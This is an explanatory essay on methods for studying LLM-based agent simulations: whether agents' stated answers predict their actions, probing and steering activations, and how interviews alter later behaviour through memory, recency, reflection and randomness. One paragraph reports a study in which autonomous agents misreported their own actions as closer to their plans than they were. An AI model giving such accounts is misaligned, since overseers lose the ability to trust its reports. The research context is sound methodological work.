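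Mooney and colleagues present this pair as an example of two open agents converging. But the second man leaned towards mountains in his first reply, when the only argument he had heard was the crisp air. He also claimed to come from the mountains, which his profile doesn't mention, and didn't say that he had changed his mind.

His prompt contained no opinion about beaches, so the software had none to store. The model generated one preference for the survey and another for the conversation. Asking the survey question several times before the conversation would show whether his 5 was stable, and asking it again afterwards would show whether the conversation had changed his answer.

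The openness scores are doubtful too. A "yes" to two of the nine questions, including one about standing firm on well-researched decisions, suggests less openness but still adds a point. Both men scored 9, so each must have said that he stands firm and also that he tends to adapt to the majority. The model may have been inclined to say yes. If the researchers had reversed the scoring of those two questions, both men would have scored 7, and an agent that answered "no" to everything would have scored 2 instead of 0.

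### What the judge may have misread

Some of the failures may come from the judge instead of the agents. In one conversation about the seasons, both agents had rated "Spring is better than Fall" at 1. One said that fall was the best, and the other called spring "muddy and full of sneezes". They agreed, but the judge gave them a 2 after every turn. It also gave two opponents of immigration a 2 and then three 1s, but gave two agents who both preferred mountains to beaches a 4 and then three 5s.

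The mountain lovers named what they liked, while the agents in the low-rated pairs mostly said "no" or "absolutely not". The judge may have mistaken rejection of the statement for disagreement with the other agent, so that a shared dislike looked like conflict, as in test 3.

It could also explain the result of test 4. Each of the three least contentious topics gives an agent an alternative it can praise (fall, mountains or Pepsi), whereas an agent that disagrees with the statements about taxes, immigration and free healthcare can only reject them. A few published conversations can't show how common the error is, but having people rate a sample of the conversations could.

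This problem affects tests 2 and 6 less because they include pairs with opposite preferences. However, the rise of 0.20 between opponents is small, and test 6 depends on the doubtful openness scores. The study gives good reason to check agents' answers against their behavior, but it is weaker evidence of how often the two conflict. The largest model it tested has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the results may not apply to much larger models.

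### Would people pass?

People don't always act on their stated attitudes either. Someone may praise exercise and never do any, or look forward to a party and then stay home. An agent that contradicts its survey answers could therefore be a realistic imitation of a person.

The study can't rule this out because it takes its human benchmark from theories. Under balance theory, for example, a shared dislike unites two people as much as a shared liking does. Mooney and colleagues did not put pairs of people through the same survey and conversation. Two strangers might soften their views on taxes out of politeness, or dislike the same thing for different reasons, so human pairs could well fail some of the six tests, particularly the one that allows no difference between topics.

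This defence matters if the agents are meant to stand in for people. It doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what the agents will do next, because an answer that doesn't predict behaviour is a poor measurement for that purpose, however human the inconsistency may be.

Even to imitate people, agents would need to be inconsistent for reasons similar to people's. *What People Almost Did* (2026) describes one teenager who drafts a post, worries about who will see it and gives up, and another who never thinks of posting. A simulation in which neither teenager posts could still be wrong about why. Reassuring them about their audience might change what the first one does but would probably not affect the second. The paper therefore proposes checking whether an agent's situation, reasoning and action fit together.

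Neither check used in Smallville tests whether an agent's answers predict what it does. An agent's claim to like beaches is believable, and it would pass a record check if the preference were in its memory stream. The agent could still tell the next person it meets that it prefers mountains, just as four of Smallville's absentees said they were interested in the party but never planned to go.

### Forecasts and plans compared with later moves

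*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' stated beliefs with their actions in the Trust Game. The first player receives $10 and decides how much to send to the second. The second player receives triple that amount and chooses how much to return.

The researchers first asked a model to predict how groups of people, such as different age groups, would compare. They then had the same model take on 50 personas and play the first player as each one, and ranked the groups by the amounts they sent. The table gives the median correlation between the predicted and actual rankings across nine attributes, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

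| What the researchers asked | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the groups by trust, without mentioning the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Rank them by trust, after reading the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Estimate how many dollars each group would send | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The wording of the question mattered a lot for some attributes. Llama 3.1 70B ranked the age groups in exactly the wrong order when the question didn't mention the game, and in exactly the right order when it asked for an amount in dollars. But asking for dollars made all three models overestimate the effect of personality. They overestimated by more than 50 percentage points how much of the variation a persona's openness explained. The correlations are rough because most attributes have only a few groups. Citizenship has two, so guessing their order at random gives a perfect correlation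 half the time.

A second experiment was closer to an interview, since the model forecast its own moves as a particular persona over several rounds. The second player always returned a fixed $1, $3 or $5 (or all it had, if that was less), so the model knew how its partner would behave. Mannekote and colleagues measured the average error over $R$ rounds:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left|\hat{s}_r - s_r\right|$$

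Here $\hat{s}_r$ is the amount the agent said it would send in round $r$, and $s_r$ is the amount it sent. If an agent forecast $5 in each of three rounds and sent $5, $7 and $8, the error would be (0 + 2 + 3)/3, or about $1.67. In most cases the error grew as forecasts lengthened from one round to six. Long-range forecasts would probably be worse in a town where other agents are also unpredictable.

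More capable models also leave many of their plans unfinished. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) had models play the strategy game Civilization VI and keep a diary that included concrete plans for the next 5 to 10 turns. The researchers checked whether the agents carried out 142 commitments from the diaries, such as founding a second city, within ten turns. Partly completed commitments counted as half. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored between 48.2% and 65.8%.

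Agents carried out some commitments late, and the combined score rose from 40.8% after five turns to 57.7% after ten and 63.4% after twenty. Other commitments may have become pointless, and the score doesn't distinguish an agent that forgot its plan from one that sensibly abandoned it after an attack. A researcher could separate the two by asking the agent, when it departs from the plan, whether the plan still stands.

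An agent's plan can predict its action very accurately when the agent acts on it directly. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), models planned a bid and then made one. When the plan named an amount, that amount correlated with the actual bid at 0.97 to 0.99 and differed from it by less than a dollar on average. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), poker agents also reliably acted on their stated conclusions, but those conclusions followed less reliably from the reasoning they gave. An interviewer may therefore learn more from asking what an agent will do next than from asking why.

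These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of time, but the pattern is plausible. A bid is a specific action, and nothing happens between the plan and the bid. But a general liking for beaches doesn't specify an action, and a whole conversation can take place before the agent acts. Questions about a specific action in the near future should give the best predictions.

Agents asked afterwards may misreport what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that autonomous agents abandoned about a quarter of their planned steps and later described events as closer to the plan than they had been. When the agents had followed the plan, their reports were accurate. If an agent's account of its day matches its morning plan, a researcher should still check the event log, because the model may have reconstructed the day from the plan.

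### Reading the model instead of asking

If an agent's answers are unreliable, researchers can try to measure what happens inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of reading activations in Llama-3.3-70B. They also changed the activations to see whether the agents' behaviour would change.

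The first method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea. The autoencoder in this study had 65,536 features, and Claude had labelled each one based on the text that activates it. To steer an agent, the researchers strengthen a feature and convert the result back into activations.

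The second method is a linear probe, which is unrelated to an interview probe. It is a simple formula trained on labelled examples to detect one chosen trait:

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned from the examples. Adding a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$ to the activations should push the model towards the trait, and subtracting it should push the model away.

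One of the four tasks was a choice between 50 tokens for certain and a 50% chance of a larger prize. The two options are worth the same on average when the prize is 100, but the unmodified agents began to prefer the gamble only at about 125. Prompts gave only crude control over this switching point. Describing the agents as "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" made them gamble for prizes of 20 to 25, less than the guaranteed amount. With the linear probe, the researchers could set the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200, with an average error of about 2 tokens.

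Internal steering was not always better. In a task that involved inventing uses for a brick, strengthening creativity features lowered the average score by 0.23, while asking the model to reason first raised it by 1.52.

Good control over the agent's choices also doesn't prove that the linear probe measures an attitude to risk. Fan and colleagues trained the probe on choices the same model made as the prize varied. Since those choices depend on the prize, the probe may partly have learned to detect large prizes. Steering could then work like raising the prize in the prompt, which would move the switching point without changing the agent's attitude to risk.

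The autoencoder's readings have a similar weakness. The three strongest features in the lottery were the same for unmodified agents and for agents with a risk-taking persona, even though the risk-takers gambled for far smaller prizes. A researcher who looked only at those features would have missed the change in behaviour. Some features, such as one for the Russian word for "brick", were also hard to connect to the task. The study tested agents one at a time and didn't compare these readings with interviews, so it can't show which would better predict what agents do in a simulated town.

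Both methods require access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because researchers have to run the model themselves to read or change its activations. Meta publishes Llama's weights, but companies that sell access to closed models typically return only text, so outside researchers could not have studied Smallville's gpt-3.5-turbo this way. Researchers also have to train an autoencoder for each model, which takes a lot of computing power. Linear probes take much less and need only hundreds of examples.

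Activations also reflect only the text that reached the model, so they would not have revealed a memory that retrieval left out, such as Rajiv Patel's memory of Sam's candidacy.

For facts that are in the prompt, asking a model can work better than reading its activations. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, shown as text. At 15 positions, they asked it whether each neighbouring cell was blocked, and every answer was correct. Reading the same facts from the model's activations during the original decision was 73% to 100% accurate, depending on the direction of the cell and whether the model had already reasoned about its move.

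However, the model could see the grid again when it answered, so it may have worked out facts that it hadn't used to choose its move. In three cases, it correctly answered that a direction was blocked even though it had chosen to go that way.

Okcu and colleagues also had little control over the model's moves when they changed its activations. Pushing the activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no better than a push in a random direction. But when they added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct, the model switched to that move in at least 62.5% of cases, even when it had strongly favoured another. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

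## How asking can change what agents do next

If a single neutral sentence can change the move a model prefers, an interview might do the same, and in a simulation with lasting memory the effects can continue after the interview ends. A perturbation is a change in later behaviour caused by asking, and it can arise in four ways. The software may save the exchange as a memory. Looking up old memories to answer a question may make them easier to retrieve later. Saved answers may trigger a round of reflection early. Finally, the interview may use simulated time or random numbers that would otherwise have gone to the run.

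### Interviews that become memories

LangChain published its own version of the Stanford agents in 2023, in which interviews use the same function as ordinary conversation. In LangChain's tutorial, a researcher questions a character called Tommie through a short helper that puts "Person A says" in front of the question and passes it to the dialogue function. That function retrieves and summarises related memories, adds a summary of Tommie and his latest memories, and has the model write his reply. It then saves the exchange as a new memory in the form "Tommie observed [the question] and said [the answer]".

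The one exception is when the model's reply lacks the required SAY or GOODBYE marker. The function then returns the reply without saving anything. In a survey of 25 agents, some might therefore remember the interview and others not, depending only on how the model formatted each answer.

LangChain's prompts include the agent's most recent memories, newest first, as space allows. Unless the prompt is already full, the one used to generate Tommie's next action will include the saved interview, so the interview can affect what he does even if it doesn't rank highly in retrieval.

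The tutorial also has an example of an interview answer that lasted. Before the interview, the model summarised Tommie as tired, hungry and settling into a new home. The interviewer then asked what he liked to do, and he replied that he enjoyed design, was talkative and liked meeting new people. After 20 events of an ordinary day, the new summary described him the same way. None of this appears in the 20 events or his reactions to them. His list of traits does include design and talkativeness, but the summary code gives the model his memories, not that list. The description almost certainly came from his interview answer, and the summary goes into every later prompt.

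A wrong answer can last in the same way. One of Tommie's first memories is of his childhood dog, Bruno. When the interviewer asked about the dog, Tommie said he had never had one, and the software saved the denial next to the original memory. A later summary still mentioned a fond memory of a childhood pet, but the denial stayed in his memory too.

The tutorial's second character, Eve, shows how easily an interview can turn into an instruction. The interviewer told her that Tommie might be anxious and asked her to keep the conversation going with lots of questions. She asked him questions, and her later summary described her as someone who "strives to keep conversations going". This description could reflect the request, the conversation itself or both. We can't tell how Eve would have behaved without the request, because there was no second Eve who never received it.

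Questions can also introduce information. In the simulation described in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, agents are asked at every step whether they currently believe that a common household item causes serious health issues. An agent that had not encountered the claim would learn of it from the question. If the software saved the exchange to the agent's memory, the researcher would be spreading the misinformation that the study is supposed to track.

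The same concern applies to interviews held before a run, such as the stored ones in SakuraMachi. Unless Kaiya and colleagues reset the agents before the murder mystery began, they had all just been discussing the murder, which would make them more likely to bring it up in the town.

In Smallville, Park and colleagues began by asking each agent whether it knew of each of the other 24. If the software had saved those questions, every agent would have started the run with every name in its memory stream. At the end, an agent could then have said it had heard of Maria Lopez only because the interviewer had mentioned her, and anyone checking its memory stream would have found the name and accepted the answer. The closing answers suggest that the software didn't save the questions, since agents apparently still denied knowing of someone about 147 times, which would be surprising if they had every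 name in memory. This is weak evidence, because an agent that remembered being asked might also have remembered saying no.

Degli Esposti avoided the problem in his survey of simulated townspeople by asking what he calls side queries. The software adds a question to the resident's narrative so far, records the answer, and leaves both out when the narrative continues. Each resident answered five questions, reacted to a message in three stages over a simulated day, and answered the same five questions again. Because the narrative didn't include the first answers, a resident who had rated its trust at 3 in the morning couldn't copy that rating in the evening. He didn't run a version with the answers left in, so his study shows how to prevent this kind of anchoring but not how large it would have been.

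### Answers that refresh old memories

Stanford's rule resets a memory's recency whenever the software retrieves it, so memories retrieved during an interview keep their reset recency even if the conversation is deleted. Students also implement recency this way in *CS 222*, a Stanford course whose page is published by joonspk-research, the account that publishes Smallville's code. LangChain's *Time-weighted vector store retriever* shows the reset in an example where a memory created at 15:30:08 comes back from a search with a last-access time of 15:30:18.

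Stanford's released software has one command for talking to an agent without saving the conversation and another for planting a thought, which is meant to change the agent, like the "inner voice" in Smallville. The unsaved conversation is the better choice for a probe, but the software still has to retrieve the agent's memories to answer. Unless it keeps their access times unchanged, the interview changes how those memories are ranked afterward.

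Suppose two memories compete for the last place in a prompt. Memory A has an importance of 0.6 and a relevance of 0.5, and the agent last used it 48 hours ago. Memory B scores 0.5 on both and was last used 10 hours ago. To keep the example simple, we add the three parts of the score without rescaling them:

| Memory | Score without a probe | Score after a probe retrieves A | Score after a probe retrieves A and B |
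|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.995⁴⁸ = 1.886 | 0.6 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.100 | 2.100 |
| B | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.995¹⁰ = 1.951 | 1.951 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.000 |

If the researcher asks nothing, memory B gets the last remaining place. If a question makes the software retrieve memory A, A gets that place instead, even if the researcher discards the answer. A also gets it if the question makes the software retrieve both memories, because they are then equally recent and A is more important.

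This change can last a long time. Suppose the agent uses neither memory again and their importance and relevance stay the same. Without the probe, B would have stayed ahead of A for another 100 hours, which is longer than Smallville's whole run. After a probe that retrieves only A, B won't overtake A as time passes, because both lose recency at the same rate. For B to move ahead again, the agent would have to retrieve it at least 21 hours after the probe, without retrieving A.

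Rescaling can make the effect larger. If A had the lowest recency score in the stream, Stanford's full rule would raise that score from 0 to 1, rather than from 0.79 to 1. But the order of the two memories matters much less if the prompt has room for both.

Repeated questions are riskier than a single one. If a researcher asks an agent every hour who is running for mayor, the agent's memory of Sam's announcement stays recent, and the agent is more likely to retrieve it when talking to a neighbour. The news could then spread faster because the researcher is measuring its spread. Asking only once, at the end of the run, avoids this.

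How much this matters depends on the software. LangChain's tutorial never supplies a simulated time, so its agents use the computer's clock. Tommie's whole day lasts only as long as the model takes to generate it, so all his memories count as almost equally recent unless the researcher sets a very steep decay. The effect can't occur in Mesa-LLM's episodic memory, where recency depends on how many steps ago the software created a memory, and retrieving the memory doesn't change it.

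### Answers that bring reflection forward

Stored answers can also make an agent reflect earlier, because their importance scores count towards the total of 150 that starts a round of reflection in Smallville. If the software stored all 25 answers of the long interview as events and the model rated each one 3 for importance, they would add 75 points, half the required total. The model chooses topics for reflection from the 100 most recent records, so the interview could make up a quarter of that material.

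The agent stores the resulting reflections as new memories. A researcher who later deletes the 25 answers would also have to find and delete every reflection that draws on them. This is possible in Stanford's system because reflections point to the records they draw on, but the agent may already have acted on one of those reflections.

LangChain's code similarly adds the importance of every saved memory, including interviews, to a running total and starts a round of reflection when the total passes a threshold. It then resets the total to zero, so a round that starts early also shifts the timing of later rounds.

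The numbers in LangChain's tutorial make this unlikely, though. The code divides each importance rating by 10 and multiplies it by 0.15. It also reads only the first character of the rating, so a 10 counts as a 1 and a memory can add at most 0.135, for a rating of 9. Tommie's threshold for reflection is 8, which the tutorial describes as relatively low. Over the whole tutorial he gains at most 47 memories, including those from interviews. These could add no more than about 6.3, so with this version of the code he would never reflect, whatever the interviewer asked. A researcher worried about this effect should first check how often the agents reflect at all.

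### Lost time and shifted random draws

An interview can change a run even if the agent's memory stays the same. CAMEL-AI allows OASIS interviews to run alongside ordinary activity, but an interview given its own time step moves the clock forward by three simulated minutes. If the researcher activates no other agents in that step, the whole site loses three minutes of activity compared with a run without the interview. In other simulators, an agent might miss a neighbour who walks past while it is answering.

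An interview can change what agents do by using up random numbers, which is easy to overlook. Many simulations use a single random-number generator to decide who acts, who meets whom and what happens. Suppose the generator's next three numbers are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and an agent starts a conversation if it draws a number below 0.5. Without an interview, the first agent draws 0.2 and talks, while the second draws 0.9 and stays silent. If the interview software draws the 0.2 first, the first agent draws 0.9 and stays silent, and the second draws 0.4 and talks. The two runs now have different conversations even though they started from the same random seed, and the difference can keep growing.

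If interviews share the simulator's random-number generator, they can change the random numbers used later in the run. This doesn't push agents' behaviour in any particular direction, so the effect averages out over many runs. But a researcher who compares one run with questions to one without could mistake the difference for an effect of the questions' content. Giving the interviews their own random-number generator solves this in the simulator's code, although the language model's own sampling can still differ between runs.

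### What experiments have found so far

No published experiment appears to have compared what generative agents do in the same simulation with and without interview questions. The existing evidence comes from language models in simpler settings, and most of it covers only one part of the process by which a question could change what an agent does next.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured how a question affects a model's activations. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations for each of eight models, with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. After each reply, they asked the model to rate a state, such as how happy it was, from 0 to 9. They also trained linear probes to read four such states from the model's activations. To isolate the effect of asking, they compared probe readings at the start of the model's answer with those at the start of its next reply in the original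 conversation, where the user continued without asking for a rating.

The happiness rating question shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, but a neutral question about the length of the model's last reply shifted it by the same amount. The shift may therefore come from any abrupt change of subject. In the original conversation, the readings at the start of two consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50. The reading at the start of the answer to the rating question had a correlation of only 0.12 with the reading at the start of the next original reply.

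Martorell and Bianchi removed each question and answer before the conversation continued, so they didn't test whether the shift would have affected later replies. Their result is more relevant to interpreting the answers. Where the ratings were clearly related to the internal readings, readings taken after the question explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.0% for readings taken before it. Even if a read-only probe doesn't change the simulation, the answer may not reflect the agent's state before the question.

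Researchers can use games to study how a stated belief affects the next action. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play games with hidden information, including a form of poker and a repeated game against an opponent with a fixed strategy. In one part of the study, they wrote beliefs about the hidden information into the model's prompt before it chose a move. The written beliefs influenced the choice more than the beliefs the researchers read from the model's activations, but they didn't reliably improve the model's results.

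This is the best available reason to expect stored answers to affect what agents do. Once the software saves "I think Francesco did it", that sentence can appear in later prompts as a written belief. It may also be a poor summary of the evidence. In four of five comparisons by Sobotka and colleagues, the beliefs that models stated when asked were less accurate than those the researchers read from the models' activations. An interviewer who gets an agent to state an early guess could therefore make that guess influence the agent's next conversation, when the agent would otherwise have dropped it. Still, writing a belief into a prompt just before a move is a much stronger treatment than saving it among hundreds of memories.

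*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a game that would suit a direct test of whether asking changes what a model does next. In this chess variant, a player can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another, and the model states its beliefs as it plays. The game's log records which piece holds the status, so researchers can check each belief exactly. The opponent is a simple program with a fixed policy that does not depend on the model's beliefs. If researchers replayed the same positions with and without the belief question, the opponent would respond identically to identical moves, so any difference would have to start with the model. They would need to repeat each position, because a model can also choose differently by chance.

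SocCogEval's solo writers provide only indirect evidence that stored answers would affect what an agent does next. Each wrote 90 texts before its questionnaire ratings changed, far more than a typical interview produces, and SocCogEval measured ratings, not actions.

### Testing for perturbation with branches

The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. The researcher saves a snapshot of the whole simulation, including its agents, surroundings, clock and random-number generator, and continues it in three branches. In the first, the researcher asks nothing. In the second, some agents answer a neutral question, such as what they had for breakfast. In the third, the same agents answer the real question, such as whether they know about the party. All three branches then run for the same simulated time, and the researcher compares what the agents do.

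The neutral question is needed because any question adds text, takes time and refreshes some memories, though the two questions refresh different ones. If agents behave the same after either question but differently when asked neither, the interview itself caused the difference. If only the question about the party changes their behavior, its content is probably responsible. The two questions should be about equally long, and the software should store both or neither.

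The outcome should come from the event log, for example how many agents heard about the party from another agent in the next 12 hours, or how many turned up. A closing interview would be a poor measure, because agents that had already answered the question might repeat their earlier answers.

Each snapshot also needs a second branch without a question, to show how much variation to expect when nobody asks anything. The numbers in this example are invented and give the number of agents who have heard about the party 12 hours later:

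| Snapshot | No question | No question, repeated | Neutral question | Question about the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 10 |

The two branches without a question differ by an average of 1.3 agents, ignoring direction. Compared with the first of these branches, the question about the party adds an average of 2.5 agents, with increases in all six snapshots. The neutral question adds an average of 0.3, with increases in four snapshots and decreases in two.

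To calculate a p-value, we treat each snapshot as one pair. If the question had no effect, the two branches in a pair could just as well have swapped places, so each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. With $n$ pairs there are $2^n$ combinations of signs, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^n}$$

With six pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, which is the result for the question about the party. For the neutral question, p is 0.69. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so at least six pairs are needed for a result below the usual threshold of 0.05.

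Six pairs is also a bare minimum because the result is significant only if all six differ in the same direction. If a question increased the spread in 80% of pairs, all six would show an increase only about a quarter of the time ($0.8^6 = 0.26$). A non-significant result from six pairs would therefore not show that the question is harmless. It would be more useful to report the average difference with an interval around it, and to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

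The snapshots should come from separate runs where possible. Six snapshots from one run can validly test that run if the branches continue independently. But they share the same town, friendships and events, so the result might not apply to another run.

Researchers can use the same method to find out which mechanism is responsible. To test storage, they could ask the same question in two branches and save the exchange in only one. To test retrieval, they could discard the exchange in both branches but restore the memories' old access times in one. Testing every mechanism this way takes many branches, and most researchers only need to know whether their own interview and settings change the outcome they care about.

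### Questioning a disposable copy

For most purposes, preventing an interview from affecting the simulation is easier than measuring its effect. The researcher copies the agent, questions the copy and deletes it. The copy may save the conversation, refresh its memories or start to reflect, but none of this reaches the original because the copy never rejoins the run. This works even when the researcher doesn't know everything the software does during an interview, which is its main advantage over a read-only setting.

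The copy has to be fully separate from the original agent. In many programming languages, copying an agent carelessly creates a second agent that uses the same list of memories, so a memory added to one appears in both. The two may also share a database or a random-number generator. If the copy can send messages while answering, it needs a copy of its surroundings too, or its neighbours in the main run could receive them.

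Copies also let researchers ask more questions. If each question goes to a fresh copy, an earlier question can't reveal the answer to a later one, and researchers can try several wordings on the same agent at the same point in the simulation. Copies need extra storage and some extra processing, but much less than running whole branches, since each copy only has to answer.

A disposable copy is the wrong choice when the interview is part of what the researcher wants to study. Someone who answers a real survey every month may start to pay more attention to its subject. To simulate that, the researcher has to let the agents remember being asked, and also needs branches without the survey to see what difference it makes.
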